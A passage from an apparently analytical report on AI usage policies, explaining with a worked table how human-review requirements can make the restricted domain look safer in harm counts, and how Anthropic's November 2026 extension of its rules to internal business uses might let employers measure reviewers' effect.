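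A restriction that works can look unnecessary because it reduces the harm that people observe. Suppose a model would wrongly cut off 1,000 families from benefits and wrongly freeze 300 bank accounts. The provider requires human review only for benefits, and the reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes. Only 200 families are then wrongly cut off, so the observed errors are fewer for benefits than for bank accounts.

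| | Harmed without any rule | Harmed with the provider's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Families cut off from benefits | 1,000 | 200 |
| Customers with frozen accounts | 300 | 300 |

A researcher who counted only the people actually harmed would conclude that the provider had restricted the safer domain, although it had chosen correctly.

This problem hardly affects the main harm scores, because they rest mostly on systems that providers' policies did not cover. That evidence is old enough to show how much harm occurred without these restrictions. Tests of language models avoid the problem too, because researchers examine the output before any reviewer can correct it. The problem is most likely to affect the zero scores for language models, since some landlords and agencies may have caused no recorded harm because a usage policy persuaded them to keep people in charge.

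The restrictions have probably not prevented much harm so far. For 14 months until November 2026, an employer could argue that Anthropic's requirements did not cover its internal rankings. Many open-source developers left out human review, and people who review biased hiring advice tend to follow it. But a rule can work before any review takes place, for example if an agency's lawyers reject a fully automated system because the provider forbids it, and nobody counts the systems that organisations decided not to build.

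Anthropic's extension of its requirements to internal business uses on 12 November 2026 makes it possible to measure their effect. An employer that already used Claude to rank candidates could record how often its reviewers now change the ranking, and check whether the people they add become good employees. If the reviewers almost never change anything, the rule prevents little harm at that employer. But Anthropic doesn't require customers to keep records of their reviews, so many may not have the data.
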